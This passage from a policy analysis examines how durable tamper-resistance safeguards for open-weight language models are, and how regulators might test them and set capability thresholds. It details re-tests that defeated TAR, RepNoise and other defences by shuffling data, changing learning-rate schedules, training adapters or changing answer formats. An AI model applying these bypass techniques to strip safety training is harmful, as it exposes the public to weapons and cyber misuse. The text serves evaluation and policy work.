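The table summarises the evidence for each method and shows how each claim has fared. It does not rank the methods, because the entries use different measures of success.

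| Method | Model size | Durability its developers claim | Durability in outside tests | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.6 to 70 billion weights | None against fine-tuning | Dozens of steps, according to Casper and colleagues; 64 harmful examples were enough at 70 billion weights in *TamperBench* | Not measured in these tests |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 8 billion | None shown against fine-tuning | Biosecurity score back to 65 per cent, from 31, after attacks of mostly 500 steps by Tamirisa and colleagues | About 1.5 points of general knowledge |
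| TAR | 8 billion | Hundreds of steps; an earlier abstract said thousands | Worst-case harmfulness about 0.76, against 0.88 undefended, in *TamperBench* | MMLU-Pro score down from about 45 to 18 per cent |
| SEAM | 8 billion | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | Harmful answers up from 2 to 73 per cent with no training, in tests by Kuo and colleagues | Some loss of ability to follow instructions |
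| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Most of the advantage gone within 293 steps after rescaling by Rosati and colleagues | No measured general loss; the model can still use hazardous documents |
| Filtering with suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens, using medicine as a stand-in | None found | Weaker biology; little general loss |

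## How far can a passed test be trusted?

Under the earlier definition, a durable safeguard must hold against every attack in a stated class that fits the budget. A single successful attack disproves durability, but a passed test shows only that the safeguard held against the attacks tried, and a laboratory can run very few of the attacks the definition covers.

Researchers ran into the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for every new defence to face an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by someone who knows how the finished defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks on them. No single method would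 have broken all thirteen, so a test that used only one method would have passed at least one weak defence.

### Two published defences, tested again

Safeguards for open-weight models have had similar problems. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful questions and answers into noise. They attacked the developers' released models and used only fine-tuning, the one threat either defence claimed to resist.

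RepNoise's developers reported that a model protected by the defence still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software fed the model the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues used the same model, data, settings and code, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. The published figure was accurate, as it fell within the range of the new results, but it came from a single favourable ordering.

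TAR's protection failed in the same way. In the original tests, two of three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the model's biology score to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each raised the score above 60 per cent, close to that of the unprotected model.

Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable. One was replacing the developers' own training software with a widely used standard program, which helped against both defences. Another was changing how the learning rate rose and fell during an attack on TAR. Qi and colleagues chose that change after noticing that TAR often ruined training runs by making the first few steps unstable, but did little to stop an attack after those steps.

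Training on harmless data also undid much of the protection, because the models, like those protected by circuit breaking, still contained the knowledge. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model regained much of its biology score after training on text its developers had meant it to retain.

The protection in the first public version of TAR could be bypassed without retraining the model. The model scored about 25 per cent when the test software checked only which answer letter it ranked highest. The score rose above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out its answers. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

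The averages reported for TAR also gave little weight to its worst results. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on one method with one dataset. Only two attacks trained an adapter, the approach that largely defeated TAR.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a safeguard should withstand, and test it with attacks designed to defeat it. They also want repeated runs with different random seeds, more than one measure of harm, and wider checks for side effects. They accept that the two defences may still make tampering harder for some attackers.

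Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later extended the finding to more defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacking ten at up to five learning rates each. At the lowest rate, TAR kept the biology score to 31 per cent for 510 steps. At the next rate up, the score passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps on average. The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* resisted the attack for 510 steps at one rate but also failed after about 126 at a higher one. All ten defences failed at some rate, but a laboratory that tested at only one rate could have certified several of them.

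Longer training can also reverse a test result. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defence kept one model below 0.07 throughout, but that model was much less capable from the start. Each run used only one random seed.

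### What forty failed attacks show

Suppose 5 per cent of the possible attack settings would break a safeguard, and a laboratory tries 40 at random. The safeguard has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, chance of passing. An attacker who tries 200 settings at random will almost certainly break it, since the chance that they all fail is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

After forty failures, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 7 per cent of settings succeed. If the share were higher, forty failures in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

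A stronger claim quickly becomes expensive. Suppose the laboratory wants to be 95 per cent confident that a particular attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, and that both choose settings at random from the same collection. For every attempt the attacker can afford, the laboratory needs

> ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58 failed attempts.

An attacker with $10,000 can afford 100 runs at $100 each. The laboratory would therefore need about 5,800 failed runs, which would cost $580,000, more than eleven times the computing budget in the invented rule. Random search is far too expensive a way to certify a safeguard, and this is the best argument for using testers who understand the defence and can look for its weak points.

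The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they seldom are. *TamperBench*, for example, used the same training algorithm and the same number of examples, 1,350, in all the fine-tuning attacks of its main search. If a safeguard resists something that every attack has in common, all the attacks will fail together. Suppose the forty trials fall into four groups of ten, and the attacks within each group either all succeed or all fail. The laboratory has then run the equivalent of only four independent trials, and the chance of missing the weakness rises from 13 to 81 per cent.

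Dependence between runs can also help the tester, who can often design a better run after studying one that failed. But an attacker can do the same, and may have read the laboratory's report before starting.

The 5 per cent depends on which settings count as possible. Adding thousands of hopeless ones would lower the figure without strengthening the safeguard. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes examples of such settings in attacks on models that were supposed to have forgotten certain material. One training algorithm recovered nothing from any model and another ruined every model, so neither result was evidence of resistance. A failed attack should count in a safeguard's favour only if the same attack works on a comparable model without the safeguard. This comparison is difficult for data filtering, because the developer may have no unfiltered version of the model.

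### Errors that more trials won't fix

A low exam score may mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or only that it doesn't answer in the expected format, as with the first version of TAR. A high score can also mislead if the attacker trained the model on exam questions. Practical tasks would be a better measure, but they take longer to grade, and nobody can safely complete a biological weapons task.

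Model size is another source of error, because researchers have tested most of these defences only on models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. A laboratory can avoid this problem by attacking the model the developer intends to publish. But developers still rely partly on evidence from small models when they choose a safeguard, and a large model that fails may be very expensive to retrain.

Developers will also learn to pass a published test. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test would create a similar temptation if developers knew its contents in advance. They could train against the listed attacks, much as TAR trains against simulated ones, and ignore all others.

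Resubmission makes a pass less trustworthy, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 13 per cent chance of passing each test. If a developer submits five versions that differ only in small, unhelpful changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent, assuming the results are independent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to the held-out data that researchers use to test a trained model. Once the developer has used the result to make changes, the old attack is no longer a fair test, and the new version needs a new one.

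A test may leave out some kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging, distillation (training another model on the first one's answers) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely) among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. They found that researchers had not yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Testing everything isn't feasible, and they note that nobody yet knows which attacks are essential to include and which are redundant.

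### What theory can rule out

A proof that no attack within the budget could succeed would make most of this testing unnecessary. Existing guarantees depend on assumptions about how the attacker trains, and two results from 2026 show how hard it would be to remove those assumptions.

Rosati and colleagues studied defences that slow fine-tuning. Where the slope of a model's error changes sharply as its weights change, training has to take tiny steps or it becomes unstable. A defender can therefore change a model so that its error curves much more sharply but its answers stay the same. When set strong enough, the researchers' defence of this kind, SpecDef, made ordinary fine-tuning collapse at every learning rate they tried.

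They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any of the model's weight tables can stretch its input, which is what SpecDef increases. By making the model up to *k* times as large, the attacker can reduce that factor to

> *M*^(1/*k*).

If *M* is a million, tripling the model's size reduces it to 100. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed a model about four times the size of the defended version. Making the defence a hundred times as strong raised this only to about ten times.

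The proof assumes that the training data is bounded and that the rest of the network can amplify signals only up to a limit. It applies to defences that leave the released model's answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that works by making harmful training take longer, but the theorem doesn't show that data filtering must fail, because a filtered model gives different answers from an unfiltered one and the attacker may have to teach it something new.

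The October 2026 paper that Rosati and colleagues wrote on information removal deals with that case. It asks whether a model that contains no information about a harmful task must be slow to learn it. A toy example is enough to show that it need not be. Let the input *x* be either 1 or −1, let the correct answer equal *x*, and let the model's answer be *ax*, with *a* = 0 at release. The model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is

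> ½(*a* − 1)²,

and the slope of the error at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore changes *a* to 1, after which every answer is correct.

The toy model learns so quickly because its design already contains the feature it needs. A real filtered model may have to assemble many pieces of knowledge, and the proof doesn't show that it could do so in one step. The result rules out a certificate based only on the absence of harmful information. A valid guarantee would also have to limit how much progress an attacker could make at every stage of the permitted training.

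Neither result rules out a safeguard that costs $27,000 to break. But a developer can't establish that cost just by showing that training is slow or that the model lacks the knowledge, so the decision to release still depends on testing the safeguard with attacks.

### A protocol for a release decision

The invented rule in the first section gave three engineers six weeks and $50,000 of computing, but did not say how they should use them. A better version might add:

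The developer gives the laboratory the weights, the training code and a full description of the safeguard. The engineers spend at least half their time on attacks designed for that safeguard. They also use attacks the laboratory has not disclosed, including some that involve no fine-tuning. They run the ten most promising settings five times each, then continue the best three to 50,000 steps, and the worst result counts. A developer whose model fails may resubmit it, but the laboratory will use new attacks.

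Giving the engineers a full description makes the attacks adaptive. Someone with the weights and several years can probably work out much of the same information, so this is less generous to the attacker than it may seem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, similarly warns that tests can overestimate security if they ignore the attacker's ability to adapt.

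The undisclosed attacks make it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the test. But outsiders cannot check attacks they haven't seen, and a developer may think a failure unfair. The laboratory could publish the budget, the measures and the broad types of attack in advance, and show the developer the successful attack afterwards. It could then add that attack to the public part of the test.

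The budget includes failed attempts, and the laboratory should list them all. Otherwise a pass after three attempts would look the same as a pass after three hundred.

Repeat runs reduce the effect of the luck that Qi and colleagues found. If a setting succeeds in one run out of five, a single run misses it 80 per cent of the time. Five runs still miss it 33 per cent of the time, so even this protocol would sometimes miss an attack that someone could repeat cheaply.

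The 50,000 steps provide a safety margin, since the rule certifies resistance to only 5,000. They also show how the score changes during the attack. A model that scores 28 per cent after 1,000 steps, 31 after 2,500 and 34 after 5,000 is under the pass mark of 35 but will probably exceed it soon. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack, alongside the results for an undefended model. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, also monitors the whole run and combines the results into a single score.

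At $50 for each 5,000-step run, the repeats would cost $2,500 and the three extended runs about $1,500. For a model a hundred times as large, the same computing would cost about $400,000, eight times the invented rule's computing budget. The engineers' wages would be $72,000 in either case, at $100 an hour and 40 hours a week. A regulator would have to pay for more computing as models grow or accept a weaker test of the most dangerous ones.

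### When an imperfect test is good enough

Supporters of a requirement can reply that other fields also rely on imperfect tests and find them useful. Car makers crash a small number of cars under a few standard conditions, and drug companies try a medicine on a small share of the people who will eventually take it.

This reply is sound for accidental loss of safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer letters isn't looking for the setting that removes the model's safeguards, so a laboratory can sample typical uses and estimate how often the safeguards fail. Qi and colleagues treat accidental loss as a separate problem from deliberate misuse, and think progress on it would be worthwhile. A safeguard that survived 200 varied, realistic fine-tunes would give ordinary users useful protection, even if an expert could remove it.

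The comparison with car crash tests is weaker when someone is trying to make the safeguard fail, because a crash test has no opponent looking for the angle at which the car's frame is weakest. Security testers do face opponents who adapt, and some still issue useful ratings by stating the attacker's tools and time, as with burglary-resistant safes. But a burglar has to open each safe separately and may set off an alarm. Someone attacking published weights can practise in private for as long as they like, and can share the result of one success with everyone else.

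An imperfect test can still be useful against deliberate attackers if regulators treat a pass and a failure differently. A failure is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, provided the attacked model has regained a real ability and not just a better exam score. Blocking release after a failure would prevent the weakest safeguards from being used to justify publishing a dangerous model. A pass supports release only if a missed attack would do limited harm, or if the regulator needs only a delay of known length. The 13 per cent chance of missing a weak safeguard in the earlier example would be far too high for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

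## At what level of capability should the requirement apply?

Most proposals exempt weak models, because tampering cannot make a model dangerous if it has few dangerous abilities to bring out and cannot easily learn more. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, describes the usual arrangement as an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place before releasing it. If the model lacks that ability, the developer only has to do the testing that shows this.

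Extending the requirement to every model would be expensive and could reduce the models' performance. The engineers' wages in the invented protocol came to $72,000 per model, and TAR lowered its model's general knowledge score by at least 7.5 points. A university with a small model would bear both burdens without preventing any harm. The primer adds that an if-then rule is easier to agree on, because people who expect dangerous abilities soon will expect the protections soon too, while people who think such abilities are remote will expect the rule to require little more than testing.

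### How much depends on the threshold

The threshold should be compared with the most dangerous performance that a well-equipped attacker can get from a model by tampering with it. Only a model that reaches the threshold needs a safeguard that survives an attack with a specified budget. But the best-tested safeguards have withstood fine-tuning that cost about $200, and a safeguard would have to withstand $12,000 or more of fine-tuning to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for only six months. At present, the threshold therefore mostly separates models that a developer could publish from models that it couldn't. Doubling or halving the attack budget would change very little, but moving the threshold would change which models people can download.

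An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, similarly treats a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat. Below that limit, the threat depends on how readily the model helps, which guardrails can control. An attacker can easily remove those guardrails from an open-weight model, so capability is the better guide to what will happen after release.

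Exempting everything below *T* assumes that the developer has measured *D* correctly. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the result of their gpt-oss test may be too low. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better tools may also appear after release and make the same weights more useful to an attacker.

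The Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, with protections required once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near. An open-weight model needs a wider buffer than a closed one because its developer can't add protection after release. Within the buffer, even a modest safeguard would be worth having in case the tests are wrong, although it would be inadequate for a model known to be dangerous.

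### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, regardless of what other models can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every company policy it examined in August 2024 used capability thresholds, and its examples include biological weapons and cyberattacks. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have used training computation and cost instead, which are easier to measure but don't show which dangerous abilities a model has.

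It is difficult to measure how much a model would really help someone make a weapon. The Carnegie primer describes an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise try to make one, some with the model and some without it, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers can instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is an exam. Exams are easier than the real task, so a low score is fairly reassuring if the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The invented rule's threshold of 60 per cent on a biology exam would therefore probably catch some harmless models.

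A relative threshold compares the model with others that people can already obtain. If a stronger model is already available to download, blocking a weaker one deprives ordinary users of it, while attackers can still use the stronger one. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. One developer's framework, dated August 2025 and hosted by METR (2025), applies similar reasoning to theft. It requires the developer to protect unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market.

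Relative thresholds are also easier to apply, since a laboratory can give two models the same test without knowing what score would show that a model could help someone build a weapon. But the comparison can't show whether either model is safe.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered both kinds of threshold before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues investigated whether a tampered version would approach the High level and whether it would be more dangerous than existing models. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that respect.

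Besides removing the model's refusals, they tried to improve its biology and hacking skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The biology training combined specialist questions with practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking a deliberately vulnerable program or code, and kept a separate professional-level set for the final test.

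They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

The tampered gpt-oss improved substantially on many of the biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

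The tampered model roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly ahead of R1 on one protocol test. It was clearly ahead of all three open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

The training barely changed the model's hacking ability. It slightly raised the score on professional hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless given hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once.

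They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

The relative comparison was cautious because Wallace and colleagues tampered with gpt-oss but not with the other open-weight models. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. The absolute comparison, which used o3, is weaker. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model similar to o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

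The researchers also did not expect the result to hold for long. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued. Safe releases would then probably need new methods, they thought, including ones that stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling in July 2026 mainly on a relative threshold, that the model should add no material risk to what open-weight models already posed. The company called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make an existing harmful ability easier to use. Inkling accepts images and sound as well as text, and users can readily customise it.

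The company's own tests of Inkling covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it in realistic settings, and ordinary misuse. One set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also had early access. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company then ran a worst-case fine-tuning study to estimate what an attacker could get from the model.

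Inkling also trails the best open-weight models on general benchmarks. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it scored 54.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 62.1 for GLM-5.2 and 80.0 for the closed Claude Fable 5. On command-line tasks, it scored 63.8 per cent, compared with 82.7 for GLM-5.2. These scores make the company's conclusion more plausible but can't establish it, because a model with modest general scores could still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

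Accessibility is harder to assess. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and its compressed version needs eight Nvidia H200 chips or four newer ones. Few people own that much hardware, but renting eight chips would cost $24 to $48 an hour at the $3 to $6 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The model's size would discourage casual users more than an organised group.

The model card doesn't set a numerical threshold for "material uplift". Another company could apply the same standard to a somewhat stronger model and reach the same conclusion, and outsiders would have trouble showing that the conclusion was wrong.

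### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that combines relative thresholds with red lines. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company would approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model cleared for the API would not automatically qualify for open release. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

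DeepSeek would assign each model a tier in each of these domains, because a model that trails the frontier on average could still lead in one dangerous area.

| Tier | The model's position in a domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
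| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; ethics committee approval |

The L2 conditions come closest to a tamper-resistance requirement. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that DeepSeek would prioritize measures that still work after release. Data filtering could qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers could not. This priority is weaker than a requirement, and the policy apparently sets no fine-tuning budget. The detailed press accounts mention none, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

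DeepSeek would also test every candidate for open release without the safety filters that protect its hosted service. This is better than testing the hosted product, since those filters don't come with a download. However, the model would still have its trained refusals. These might make it perform well in the test, but an attacker could remove them with a little fine-tuning. To estimate the worst case, DeepSeek would have to tamper with the weights as well, and the press accounts do not describe this step.

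A related problem concerns the model's tendencies. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can but has no inclination to, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That distinction makes sense for a hosted model, and for accidents with an open-weight one. It offers much less reassurance about deliberate misuse, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations.

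L3 requires a documented margin between the remaining risk and the red line. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which takes into account where a model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The company would keep this record internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. If the risk were unacceptable, DeepSeek could pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

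The ethics committee would have at least seven members from departments including safety, law, product and management. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee could invite outside experts when necessary. Most of the people involved would work for the company that wants to release the model, although ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

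The policy's status is unclear. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website on 4 December, one day after its publication. Guancha printed screenshots from both days but reported no explanation from the company. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning any removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the document to correct it or because it changed its mind, so the tiers are better read as what the company was considering than as a settled commitment.

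### Do relative thresholds rise with every release?

Wallace and colleagues share the concern, raised earlier, that small increases in risk can add up. The arithmetic is simple. Let *D*\* be the highest worst-case score of any published model and *m* the increase that a regulator considers immaterial. A relative rule allows a release if

> *D* ≤ *D*\* + *m*.

Suppose that *D*\* is 40 per cent on the invented biology exam, *m* is 3 points, and a score of 60 per cent would indicate real danger. Seven releases, each 3 points above the last, would all pass, and would take the best published model to 61 per cent. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, so one release from each could be enough to reach the danger level.

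A regulator can't easily solve this by making *m* very small, because test scores are noisy. The filtered biology test used by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, has 868 questions. If two models each score about 40 per cent on a test of that length and their errors are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 4.6 points, so a 3-point increase would often be indistinguishable from none. Comparing the models question by question would help, but small increases would still be hard to detect.

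The threshold can also rise suddenly. If one careless developer publishes a model that scores 70 per cent, every other developer is then allowed to publish models that score 70. DeepSeek's tiers have this weakness too. The press accounts mention a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so a dangerous model could fall into L1 because somebody else had already released a more dangerous one. An unchanged model could also move down from L3 to L2 because the leading closed models had improved.

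Supporters of relative thresholds can answer that the careless developer caused the harm, and that holding back later models won't undo it. This is a serious argument when a later model offers attackers nothing new. But a later model could run on cheaper hardware, work in more languages or be easier to fine-tune, which is why Thinking Machines looked beyond capability scores. More copies from more developers would also make it harder for hosting sites and cloud companies to keep dangerous models out of ordinary use. DeepSeek's policy at least covers this cumulative effect, since 程 reports that the company would record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

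A regulator could limit the upward drift by fixing the baseline. If every release had to stay within 3 points of the original 40 per cent, the first model in the example would pass at 43 and the second would fail at 46. Stronger models would spread anyway, so the baseline would eventually become unrealistic and the regulator would have to decide openly whether to raise it.

An absolute threshold would be a better trigger, with the availability of other models treated as grounds for an exception. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could argue that an equally dangerous, unprotected model was already in wide use, so a durable safeguard would achieve little. The developer would have to support this claim by comparing tampered versions of both models in the same domain. A model released under such an exception should not count as the baseline for the next one, because otherwise successive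 exceptions could allow increasingly dangerous models to be released without the safeguard.

### Biology and cybersecurity

The gpt-oss results also suggest that a durability test designed for biology would work badly for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and rarely found anything useful on the web during them. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These are weaknesses in general ability that developers are trying to fix for every user.

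Dangerous biology depends more on specialist knowledge, which a developer can remove. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering documents before training, although their models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Partial filtering may achieve little, because a fact that appears in many documents can easily remain in the data after half of them are removed. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

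Filtering may also be less suitable for specialised biological models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a framework that tests whether fine-tuning and probing can recover knowledge that filtering was supposed to remove. It measures how well the model then predicts dangerous properties of viruses. The article concludes that filtering alone isn't enough for these models. A regulator would therefore need separate evidence for them, even if filtering worked well in chatbots.

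Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate scientists. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has also shown that a developer can confine dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful uses, to a removable part of the weights. In principle, a developer could publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted researchers. The published version would still need a durability test, since an attacker could try to teach it the missing material.

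Offence and defence are much harder to separate in cybersecurity. Someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program first has to find it, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A list of such flaws could help defenders write repairs, but it could also help attackers break into computers whose owners hadn't installed the repairs.

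观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If they succeed, outsiders will need to test how quickly fine-tuning restores those abilities and how much defensive skill the models have lost. DeepSeek's policy counts defensive uses as a benefit of release, since a security team can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

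Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological threats also need to last for different lengths of time. Companies can repair software faster than governments can prepare for a new biological threat, so a cyber safeguard could be useful even if it were much easier to break than a biological one.

A durability test for biology should therefore include long fine-tuning runs on scientific papers, documents supplied in the prompt, and practical tasks with harmless materials. A test for cybersecurity should measure complete attacks on simulated networks, because exam questions would not measure planning and persistence, the skills that limited gpt-oss. It should also check whether the safeguarded model can still find and repair flaws. If the developer relies only on refusals, the laboratory can expect them to fail, so the worst-case fine-tuning test will be more informative than a durability test.

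DeepSeek's other two domains fit this approach less well. Persuasion is a general skill that a model can learn from many kinds of text, so filtering is unlikely to remove it. Loss of control could occur without an attacker, for instance if a company's ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's tendency to accept correction. A laboratory would learn more about that risk from many realistic, well-meaning fine-tunes than from a few hostile ones.

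## What can ratings for safes and smartcards teach?

Laboratories rate safes and smartcards on the assumption that a capable attacker can eventually get in. The rating measures how much effort that would take, and a tamper-resistance rule needs the same measure for a safeguard. Manufacturers have been standardising burglary tests for nearly a century, according to *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a comparison of more than 50 standards by the European trade association ESSA.

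### Minutes with listed tools

The American standard for safes, UL 687, measures resistance to attack in minutes. A TL-15 safe has to resist common hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes how two skilled testers attack a TL-15 safe with a fixed list of tools, including drills of up to half an inch. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, which is too small for most people's hands. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so the testers can stop to think or change a drill bit without using up time.

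Other classes cover harsher attacks. In UL's (2009) list, TRTL safes also resist cutting torches, TXTL safes resist explosives as well, and "X6" means the testers attacked the body of the safe as well as the door. Even Security Safe Store, which sells these safes, describes the protection from a lower-rated TL-15 safe as "a limited degree of protection" in its *Burglary Rating Classification*.

A rating in minutes is useful because the buyer can compare it with the time guards take to respond to an alarm. It also tends to understate the time a burglar would need. ESSA notes that laboratories usually break in several times faster than burglars do, because they test regularly, study the drawings and get several tries.

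The minutes mean little without the list of tools, though. ESSA gives the example of UL 291, the American standard for cash machines, which has two levels that both last 15 minutes. The second level allows different tools, and ESSA estimates that a machine that passes it is at least four times as secure as one that passes the first. A count of fine-tuning steps also means little without the attack settings.

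### Resistance units

The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, builds the choice of tools into the score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which a newer one has since replaced. Testers score each attack in resistance units:

> *V* = (*t* × *c*) + *BV*.

Here *t* is the number of minutes the testers spend using tools, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool they use, and *BV* is the sum of the tools' basic values. A tool's coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes somebody more likely to notice the burglary. Its basic value reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry to the site and use well.

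A small hand saw has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, so six minutes of sawing scores 30 units. A heavy electric breaker has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, so six minutes of breaking scores 85, plus a few units for accessories. If no other way of making a hole about 12 centimetres across scored lower, the safe would meet one of the two conditions for grade III, which requires at least 80 units for such a hole. The other condition is that opening the door, or making a hole big enough to empty the safe, must score at least 120. Grade X, the top grade for safes, requires 900 units for the small hole and 1,350 for opening or emptying the safe.

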